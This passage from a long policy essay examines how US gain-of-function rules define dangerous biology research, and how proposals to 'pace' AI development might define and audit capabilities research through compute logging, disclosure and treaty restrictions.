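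A measure of general ability is enough for some dangers. Pachocki and Kaplan worry most that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can oversee them. This risk comes from general ability, so a measure of general ability is roughly the right one. Loss is a better measure than compute here, and a capability score taken after all training is better than either. For biological weapons or computer break-ins, compute and loss can only pick out the models that are worth testing. Compute is still useful for that, as long as people don't treat a model below the compute threshold as safe.

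## Defining dangerous biology by outcome: gain-of-function rules

Computing power and training loss are indirect measures of what a model can do. For two decades, American biosecurity policymakers have tried to define danger directly, by naming the changes to a microbe that would make it dangerous. Because this definition is based on capabilities, it can cover a hazard in an organism that nobody thought to list. But to apply it, someone has to predict what an experiment will produce before anyone has done it.

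### From lists of organisms to lists of results

The older method is to list dangerous microbes and toxins. Congress ordered the first list in 1996 to control shipments between laboratories, and in 2002, after the anthrax letters, it extended the controls to anyone who possessed a listed agent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the select agent programme covered 8,599 registered people and 226 registered organisations in 2023, and a federal agency must certify each organisation's plans for safety, security and emergencies.

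The select agent rules mostly don't depend on what a laboratory does with a listed agent. A team developing a vaccine against a listed bacterium works under much the same rules as a team making that bacterium deadlier, and the rules don't cover a team that makes an unlisted bacterium deadlier.

In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed judging research by the kind of experiment rather than by a list of organisms. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds that scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out: experiments that would show how to defeat a vaccine, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted scientists to review one another's plans,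 starting with the safety committees that universities already had, and did not propose a ban.

The government adopted the idea in 2012, during the dispute over the two H5N1 papers, but required extra review only if researchers worked with one of 15 named agents and could reasonably anticipate one of seven effects, which makes 105 combinations. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) points out that all 15 were already select agents, so the rule applied to scientists who were used to assessing risks and dealing with regulators. Limiting the rule to these agents made it easy to follow but also meant that it missed a lot.

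A series of accidents in government laboratories led the White House to pause funding in October 2014 for projects that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that an agency head could let a project continue only by finding it "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered.

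The framework that replaced the pause in 2017 stopped naming specific viruses and instead covered any experiment expected to enhance a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. In one NIH-funded study, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of several bat coronaviruses, and the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics thought the pause and the later framework should both have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the researchers had enhanced nothing. NIH reportedly reached the same conclusion. The two sides agreed on what the experiment had produced, but whether it counted as an enhancement depended on what they compared it with.

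Outsiders could not judge how well the framework worked overall, because the Department of Health and Human Services did not publish how many projects were withdrawn after it sent them for review, or why it approved the others. Without this information, they cannot count the framework's false alarms or misses.

A policy issued in May 2024 would have combined the two approaches, with more than 100 listed agents in one category and any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential in the other. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump issued an executive order withdrawing it, suspending "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asking for a replacement within 120 days.

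The order left institutions in what Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, called a "policy vacuum". The deadline for a replacement passed in September 2025 without one, and Britschgi (2025) reported that month that biosafety advocates feared the administration was backing away from its promise. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the US Government describes it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

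| Rule | Organisms it covers | Results it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Any microbe | Seven kinds of experiment |
| 2012 policy | 15 select agents and toxins | Seven effects |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | More harmful, or more transmissible through the respiratory route |
| 2017 framework | Pathogens likely to cause a severe pandemic | More transmissible or more harmful |
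| 2024 policy (withdrawn) | More than 100 listed agents, plus any potential pandemic pathogen | Nine effects for listed agents, enhancement for the rest |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven effects, if they could have significant societal consequences |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seven effects, if they could have significant negative societal consequences |

### The 2026 definition

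The policy forbids federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative societal consequences. In plain words, the outcomes are:

- making an agent's effects more harmful
- weakening useful immunity or a vaccine
- making an agent resistant to a useful treatment, or harder to detect
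- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

These closely follow the 2012 effects, but small wording changes have broadened them. The new vaccine outcome drops the 2012 exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification. Instead, in a footnote, reviewers are asked to weigh the value of medical products. The 2025 order, as reproduced in NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), began by describing research that could cause disease by making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. Read strictly, this would have excluded many studies of drug resistance, because a resistant microbe isn't necessarily deadlier or more contagious. The 2026 definition omits this opening. A "biological agent" can now be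 any microbe, or part of one, that can harm any living thing or spoil food or equipment.

Taken alone, the seven outcomes would cover much ordinary medical research. Adapting a human virus to laboratory animals to test a drug changes which species the virus infects. Weakening a virus for use as a vaccine may change which tissues it infects. Separating dangerous research from the rest therefore depends mostly on the test of societal consequences.

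That test is new to this kind of policy. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, think it is an improvement. University safety committees usually ask whether containment is adequate, whereas this test is whether society could accept what would follow if containment failed. They also think that reviewing outcomes suits newly designed organisms better than a list does, since nobody can list an organism that does not exist yet. But the 2025 order gave no criteria for judging the consequences, and Delarosa and colleagues urged scientists to write some.

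The 2026 policy defines a significant negative consequence rather loosely, as an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and lost trade in a farm commodity. Several smaller effects, including losses to tourism or fishing, can together count as significant. An information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, can also count. The research only has to be capable of causing such a consequence, and the policy does not specify how likely the consequence must be.

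The rules try to grade the likelihood of the seven outcomes. A project with a "substantial risk" of one is forbidden. The lower category, "potential" dangerous research, covers projects where experts would expect an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An agency can fund these projects after a national board has reviewed them. Suppose a panel agrees that a project has a 3% chance of making a virus more transmissible. One member could call that highly unlikely, another non-trivial, and a third, thinking about pandemics, substantial. The project would then need no review, a long review, or a new funder, depending on which member's reading was adopted.

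The wording also leaves the purpose of the board's review unclear. The board is supposed to make sure that a potentially dangerous project isn't actually dangerous, and the researchers must submit a plan for changing their experiments to ensure this. But the policy defines this plan as "not a plan on how to allow" potentially dangerous research, even though the board has the power to allow such research. The policy probably means that reviewers should redesign a project until nothing dangerous is left in it. Some projects could continue after these changes, but others could not, because their purpose is to study the dangerous property.

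Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could implement the resulting policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. This criticism is more damaging than it would be from an opponent of regulation, because he wants strict limits and can't tell whether these are strict. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who worried that the DNA screening policy was too narrow, thinks this one is meant to chill all research related to infectious disease.

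The government answers that some experiments are not worth their risk under any conditions, because an enhanced pathogen that escaped could harm far more people than the research would help. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* also presents independent review of borderline projects as better than leaving each agency to decide. A vague rule does have the advantage of being hard to evade. The Congressional Research Service had warned Congress that researchers could manipulate a narrow definition to keep their work outside it, and that a broad one could disrupt unrelated fields such as bioenergy.

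### A harmless project, step by step

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants a faster test for drug resistance in a common bacterium. The team compares stored patient samples and finds a genetic change that seems to cause resistance to one antibiotic. To confirm this, the team makes the same change in a weakened laboratory strain, which several other antibiotics still kill. The test would help doctors choose the right drug sooner.

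The bacterium can cause disease, so it counts as a biological agent. The project also matches one of the seven outcomes, because the team will make the bacterium resistant to a useful treatment. The likelihood standard doesn't exclude the project, because it excludes only improbable results and the team is making the resistant strain on purpose.

The project's classification therefore depends on its consequences. A weakened strain that doctors could treat with other drugs would not overwhelm hospitals, so a sensible reviewer would place the project outside both categories. A more cautious reviewer might point out that information hazards also count and that the team plans to publish which change causes resistance.

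The computational half of the project needs no such judgement, because the policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as of concern. The team can compare genomes on a computer, and the rule applies only once the team plans to alter a bacterium. The exemption covers a great deal of harmless analysis, but it also covers someone who uses an AI design tool to invent a dangerous microbe and stops before making it, even if the design is itself an information hazard. The White House has promised a group of officials to monitor this area.

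Next, the lead researcher must decide which category, if either, the project belongs to and attest to the decision in writing, and the university must certify it. If the researcher attests that the project is in neither category, it proceeds like any other application. The funding agency checks the attestation if it is considering funding the project, and the national board may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year.

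A random audit is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If agencies received 40,000 negative attestations a year and ten of them were wrong, a full audit would examine 10,000 projects and include two or three of the ten. The board's staff would have to review about 40 projects every working day and still recognise the errors. The audit is probably more useful as a deterrent.

The penalties are a deterrent. As with the DNA screening policy, they include the loss of current funding and a ban of up to five years, and can apply to the whole university. Compliance also counts as material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who knowingly make false claims. Even an honest researcher can lose funding for failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result.

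The alternative is to attest that the project might be dangerous. A university committee of at least five experts then helps write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, then a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The national board aims to give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or an urgent national security case. If the agency funds the project, the university committee reviews it every year.

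A researcher who wrongly calls a project harmless could lose five years of funding, while one who wrongly calls it potentially dangerous loses some months. Cautious researchers will therefore send harmless projects for review, taking up time that reviewers should spend on dangerous ones. A less cautious researcher may decide to study something else, and no record of the policy's false alarms will include that lost research.

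Reviewing proposals alone can miss surprises like the mousepox result, so the 2026 policy requires federally funded teams to keep evaluating their work. If the work may have become dangerous, the team must stop at once and tell the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone other than the researchers would then learn of the discovery before publication, though the discovery could not be undone.

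It is unclear whether the national board exists yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set it up and 120 days to publish guidance, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* projected that the policy would start working in mid-November. Both deadlines had passed by early December 2026 without a prominent announcement of the board or the guidance. The guidance may not be formally late, because another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. A draft biosafety policy that NIH opened for comment in August is separate and does not explain how to apply the definition. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 stay paused until both the guidance and the board exist.

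### The projects suspended in 2025

Those projects are the best available evidence of which research an outcome-based definition covers in practice. On 18 June 2025, NIH announced that it would suspend all work that met the executive order's definition, with no exceptions, and gave every grant holder until 30 June to look for more such work.

By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organisation that works on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, about half the total. NIH had flagged 12 of these under the outcome about resistance to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. A letter from NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another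 172 awards for possible suspension.

Treatment Action Group is not neutral, but other scientists raised similar concerns. The American Society for Microbiology, writing for 40 organisations in ASM (2025), complained that the orders had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. It also said that agencies and their staff reportedly disagreed about how to read the order.

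NIH's experts had produced a shorter list. The Washington Post reported that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. NIH did not deny overruling them. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces the agency's statement, which said officials had asked staff for every project that could fall under the definition. According to the statement, staff had instead "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects did, and Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. The pause was temporary, and the coming policy would settle each case.

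This defence is a reasonable reading of the instructions. A first search meant to miss nothing should be wide, and the people running it should not quietly narrow it. But here a flag from that search stopped the work, and the second check depended on a policy that appeared a year later and on a board that may not exist yet. For a team with salaries to pay and living samples to maintain, a seventeen-month pause may differ little from a cancellation.

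No one has published a final decision on the 40 suspensions, so it would be too strong to call them all false alarms, and one or two may have deserved a closer look. But nobody has shown that any of the tuberculosis projects was dangerous. Several probably matched the outcome as written, because a common way to confirm that a gene causes resistance is to see whether a microbe with the gene survives the drug. NIH might have released most of them if it had seriously assessed the societal consequences, and it had people able to do that.

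### What the term "gain of function" catches

In a much larger study, Godbold and colleagues collected about 20,100 biomedical papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract, then used software and human reviewers to look for any that matched the seven outcomes. Nearly three-quarters of the papers collected did not mention a microbe. They were about mutations, mostly in people, in fields such as cancer and brain research.

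Only 145 papers, or 0.7%, appeared to concern dangerous gain-of-function research, so a monitor that flagged the phrase "gain of function" would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Of the 145, 59 were reviews or policy discussions and 86 reported experiments. Of those 86, 47 were about microbes' resistance to drugs, which had mostly arisen naturally. The other 39 were about how microbes cause disease, and on closer reading only 15 of them seemed to involve the dangerous kind of work.

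It would also miss most of the relevant work. Separately, Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which researchers had moved a disease-related gene into a different microbe and given that microbe a new harmful function. Only about a dozen used the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Some of the 62 experiments were quite safe, since a microbe that has gained only the ability to stick to human cells cannot yet hurt anyone. But scientists who do the relevant work plainly don't describe it in the terms politicians use.

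The same study provides the best argument for replacing the old list of famous pathogens, which was evidently a poor guide to where this kind of experiment takes place. Of the 15 papers that seemed to involve dangerous work, 12 were on bacteria or viruses that were not select agents, so the 2012 policy would not have covered them. Some of these experiments may be harmless, since an experiment can match one of the seven outcomes without threatening society.

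Godbold and colleagues propose improving the definition by tying it to what particular genes do and giving reviewers worked examples. This would make decisions more consistent, but it has the same limits as screening DNA by function. Reviewers could use the scheme to decide whether a project matches an outcome, but they would still have to judge the consequences without it.

Funding rules also fail to fully cover research done without federal money, however well they are worded. A 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service put a quarter of American research on human pathogens in the private sector. The 2026 policy only encourages companies with no federal money to follow it, and warns that ignoring it may affect their chances of getting such money later. Universities that receive federal funds must report potentially dangerous work paid for by others, but the ban does not cover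 that work. Extending the ban would take new legislation or regulation, which a group of officials is to explore.

### What earlier rules cost

Scientists often complain that such rules drive people out of useful research. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), several said that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even low-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. Their claim is believable, but it is testimony from people with an interest in lighter rules, and measurements of the effect are rare.

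The best-known study concerns the select agent programme. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. After the laws, more papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and more institutions worked together. But one type of anthrax research lost some of its foreign collaborators, and authors left the field faster than they left research on a bacterium that was not on the select agent list.

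The large change was in cost. A paper on these agents took roughly two to five times as much American funding as before. The rules are one likely reason, since locks, background checks, inspections and record-keeping all cost money. But Congress also increased biodefence funding enormously in the same years. Some of that money went to newcomers who needed time to produce anything, and a field whose funding rises suddenly tends to produce less with each extra dollar. The study can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the new funding.

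It is therefore weak evidence that controls reduce research, and somewhat better evidence that they make research more expensive. It is also a poor guide to the 2026 policy, because the select agent rules came with a large increase in funding and did not forbid the work. The new policy forbids some of the work and brings no comparable funding, so researchers who find the rules too burdensome have less reason to stay. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should be investing in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat illness.

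### Mirror organisms

The policy contains one much narrower prohibition. Two footnotes state that the outcome about making an agent more harmful "includes creation of mirror organisms". No one has made such an organism, so the ban tests whether regulators can clearly define what is prohibited before any example exists.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can make the opposite forms. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking these down, so they can last longer in the blood, which makes them attractive as medicines. Doctors already use one drug made mostly of mirror-image amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, to treat a hormone disorder in people on kidney dialysis.

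A mirror organism would be a living cell built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, and Adamala had given up a project to do so. They thought making one was probably at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe. They did not object to mirror-image medicines, which chemists can make without any living cell.

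The line between a molecule and an organism meets most of the tests for a workable definition. A cell that feeds and multiplies is easy to tell from a drug in a vial. The ban on mirror cells blocks almost no legitimate work, because no hospital, company or branch of science depends on them. By contrast, thousands of laboratories have to study antibiotic resistance because patients are already dying of resistant infections.

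A rule that applied only to a finished organism would take effect too late, when most of the dangerous knowledge already existed. The policy partly addresses this by also covering research that "seeks" a forbidden outcome, so a federally funded team can't openly set out to build a mirror cell. It doesn't settle what happens to a team with a different aim whose work would make a mirror cell easier to build.

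Scientists disagree most about whether to allow work on a mirror-image ribosome, a version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. Drug developers want one because it could make long mirror-image proteins far more easily than chemists can, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Some researchers would therefore forbid it now, while others would allow all work on molecules and forbid only attempts to assemble something that can reproduce. The 2026 policy appears to allow it, since a ribosome is not an organism and cannot cause disease by itself. A strict reviewer might still call the work potentially dangerous because it could lead to a mirror cell.

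The two camps differ partly because they value the drugs differently. Chemists can already make short mirror-image molecules, so the medical argument for a ribosome depends on how much the longer ones would add. The camps also disagree about how much work would remain after someone built the ribosome. If assembling a living cell would still take decades, banning only that last step would leave plenty of time to act and deprive medicine of nothing. If it would take only a few years, the ban would have to start earlier, with molecules that are harmless in themselves, and regulators would again have to judge research by what someone might do with it next.

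## Telling AI capabilities research from other AI research

The American gain-of-function policy names seven results for reviewers to look for. Nobody has a comparable list for machine learning, where many people now want to limit the research that makes AI models more capable. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The signers thought their companies were close to fully automating AI research, and that this would be dangerous. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found some evidence that the companies were close, but noted that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies.

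In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development goes, rather than stopping and later restarting it. One popular method is to limit the computing power that companies use to improve their models. A company would keep its chips but use more of them to serve customers, build products or study safety. IFP favours this shift because a general slowdown could also delay economic growth and new cures.

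Slowing or stopping the work that improves models requires someone to decide which work that is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

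A sufficiently broad pause avoids the need to tell capabilities research from other AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option, which is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but the rule would also stop any safety research that needs a lot of computing power.

### A definition that prefers false alarms

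On 17 November 2026, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition for use in laws or voluntary commitments. They wanted it to meet three requirements:

- Restricting the computing power that goes to capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- It should still do so when companies change or relabel their work to avoid the restriction.
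- Reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves models.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated definition because it lets companies spend the rest of their computing power on safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition exempts external access, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the limit. Westover and Sheffield would consider counting one or both of the narrow categories as capabilities work if auditors found the definition too hard to apply.

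They say that no classification can perfectly match the work that ends up improving models, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. They would much rather mistakenly count harmless work as capabilities research than leave out work that speeds up AI progress.

Labelling research "capabilities" by default is easier to defend here than in biology, because most research at a leading AI company is meant to improve models, while a much smaller share of biology research is dangerous. In one illustrative budget, research to improve models takes 64% of a company's computing power and other research takes 4%. An auditor who labelled all of it "capabilities" would be right about 64/68, or 94%, of the computing power used for research. But the other 6% includes the safety research that supporters of pacing most want to protect, so even a few false alarms could do a lot of damage.

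### Logging and disclosing computing power

That budget comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a scheme for making companies show how they use their chips. A company would first log every job. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For a customer's query, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on the exchange. Because chips differ in power, the company would convert chip hours into a common unit.

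AI programs and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The main examples are experimenting to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models to support any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from computing they report as something else.

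Westover and Sheffield's wording varies in strength. Their general rule covers "any positive" effect, but they define other research as work with "minimal" side effects on capabilities. A safety project that slightly improves capabilities counts as capabilities research under the general rule but may not under the category definition. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about it, which Westover and Sheffield wanted to avoid.

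Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company before and after it shifts its computing power:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the output | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

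Output that the company trains on counts towards capabilities, so the total falls from 66% to 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why the sorting rule matters. Moving a few percentage points between the two kinds of research could double the apparent safety budget or reduce it to zero.

The company would publish such a table, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and the company would publish any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the disclosure first as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later somewhere with more legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures.

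The random sample is good at revealing large mistakes. If wrongly labelled projects used 10% of the computing power in the sampled categories, the chance that at least one appeared among the 30 projects would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If they used 1%, the chance would be 26%. Repeating the sample every two weeks would raise these chances, but someone would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

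Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error is larger than the share the example company originally used for other research. The disclosure could then confirm a deep cut in capabilities research, but not that the company had doubled the computing power it used for safety.

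The blog edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. It calls the estimate rough and expresses limited confidence in any particular detail of the scheme. Leicht is more doubtful about the whole approach and thinks limits on inputs look fairly easy to game.

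### Interpretability work with a useful by-product

Suppose a safety team uses 1% of a company's computing power for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. The team is looking for hidden goals, but it also finds that part of the network does nothing useful. Removing that part makes all of the company's capabilities research 5% more efficient. If capabilities research uses 64% of the company's computing power, the gain is equivalent to another 3.2% of the total, more than three times what the project used.

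Dean and Larsen's general rule would count the project as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false alarms supports the same classification, although the project might have qualified as narrow safety work when it began. As with the mousepox experiment, nobody could have classified the work by its result in advance. The company might have reported it as safety research for months before anyone noticed the by-product. Auditors could then reclassify it, but other safety teams would learn that reporting a useful by-product can cost them part of their budget.

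AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell capabilities research from safety research, because companies know more than regulators do and most research will probably mix the two. It proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. The share could start at 5%, which would be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities research, and later rise to perhaps 25%.

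Under this rule, the interpretability team would have to publish the efficiency gain, which competitors could then use, but it would not have to prove that its work was purely about safety. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would therefore fund all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check what the company had published, which is much easier than judging what the research was for.

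A publication rule changes the company's incentive, but the by-product still speeds up training, now at every company that reads the paper. The rule could also discourage useful safety work. AI Futures Project acknowledges that researchers may avoid testing a company's newest code and algorithms if they then have to reveal them. Daniel Tan guessed in May 2026 that AI companies already have a store of research on making models behave as intended that they can never publish, because it is too close to their training secrets. If he is right, the safety research most relevant to the latest models would be the hardest to do under a publication rule. AI Futures Project would allow case-by-case exceptions, which would help, but auditors would again have to judge individual projects.

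### Training on human feedback

Interpretability research may improve capabilities by accident. Training a model on human feedback often aims at both safety and capability. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train it to produce more of the kinds people prefer. Raters may reward a refusal to help with a weapon, and also a correct proof or a clear explanation.

Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists learning from human feedback among the techniques behind substantial algorithmic progress after pretraining.

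A training run that teaches both coding and harmlessness clearly counts as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's general rule. The rule does not seem to allow an auditor to divide the run, for example by counting 10% of the computing power as safety work if 10% of the tasks taught harmlessness. Practice on one task can improve performance on another, and the rule counts any positive effect.

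If the whole run counts toward a tight cap, harmlessness training would compete with coding practice for the same small budget. Companies would still do some of it, since customers want a model that behaves well, but the rule would give them a reason to do less. It seems worthwhile to make a narrow exception for separate runs that, for example, only teach a finished model to refuse weapons requests. The log would already contain the data and code, so an auditor could check what such a run was teaching.

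### A university paper on cheaper training

A paper on a cheaper way to train models is capabilities research by almost any definition. But if it came from a university, the two November proposals would largely not cover it, because both concern the computing power that AI companies use. They would count the method only once a company began testing it.

FlashAttention, which a team of mostly Stanford researchers published in 2022, is a good example of capabilities research. It computes attention, a central calculation in language models, with the same result as the standard method but moves less data around in the chip's memory. Developers adopted it widely because it made training faster without changing what the model learned.

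Barnett estimates that the experiments in the FlashAttention paper used about 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which one advanced chip could finish in about 18 days. A company with 100,000 such chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in each two-week reporting period. This work would take about 430 of them, or 0.0013%, which is too small a share to show up in rounded figures.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little computing power as negligible, so it hardly matters how their definition classifies them. This keeps the scheme practical, because auditors don't have to assess conversations between researchers or calculations on a laptop. It also means their definition works well only if ideas that take little computing power to develop contribute little to progress.

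Barnett's evidence suggests that research using little computing power contributes a lot to AI capabilities. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original papers had used. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine used a negligible number of operations, although testing such methods at scale can require many chips for a short time. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. California's threshold for training runs is 2.5 million times higher.

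*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, citing DeepSeek-V3, whose developer came close to the frontier despite limits on its hardware.

The assumption is still more plausible than these figures suggest. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing on large models. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a company under a cap would have less computing power to find out. The share of research that needs little computing power may also be shrinking. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the median would reach 10²⁴ by 2028. But Barnett points out that researchers with less computing power would use it more carefully, so a cap might block fewer ideas than his estimate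 implies.

Automation may also make the search for new ideas easier to detect. Chip logs don't record a person thinking of a better training method, but thousands of AI agents looking for one use computing power to reason, and Dean and Larsen would count that reasoning as capabilities research. Ignoring research that takes little computing power therefore seems reasonable for a limit that lasts a few months at heavily automated companies. Over several years, outside researchers could accumulate ideas from such research that companies would be ready to use as soon as the limit ended.

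### A treaty that would restrict the research

Some people would therefore restrict AI research directly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model eventually needed only one consumer chip, governments could no longer prevent its development by monitoring computing power. A single advanced chip can do roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so it could produce a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today in about eight years if the requirement fell threefold annually, or in a little over two if it fell 60-fold.

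The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit where Barnett works, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It would also create a category of restricted research, including better methods for creating frontier models, more efficient ways to develop or run AI, and training methods designed for scattered or consumer hardware. The category also covers forms of AI other than machine learning and better AI chips. An international body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Lifland cites the MIRI plan as one possible model for an international deal.

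The university paper would plainly be restricted, however little computing it used. Interpretability research could continue, but the team in the earlier example might have to report its efficiency gain and stop developing it. Improvements to methods for training on human feedback could also be restricted if they made frontier models more capable. The definition is based partly on knowledge, like the one for Restricted Data in American atomic law, and would cover an idea as soon as someone began working on it.

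Defenders of open research can object that most machine-learning researchers work on improving methods. A student who makes a speech recogniser fit on a hearing aid is also finding a more efficient way to run AI. Cheap training methods let universities study models they could not otherwise afford, including for safety research. The restriction on other forms of AI could also block a design that is easier to understand and control. The international body could permit such projects, but researchers would have to ask first, and some would choose another subject instead.

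Another objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but to find a new training method they would have to watch researchers, read their drafts and question them about their work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that monitoring or shaping algorithmic research is uncommon, largely because of political and practical problems, including worries about innovation and oversight capacity. In the United States, a ban would also face the legal question that the *Progressive* case left open.

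Barnett acknowledges that limiting new algorithms would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks, but thinks giving up some speed for safer development is probably worth it. His data support part of the case for a research ban, since only very tight caps on computing would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but they do not show that a ban would work. Violations would probably be hard to detect because the experiments need little computing power. The treaty makes most sense if the danger is extreme and the delay needs to last many years, as Lifland and MIRI believe.

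### The European research exemption

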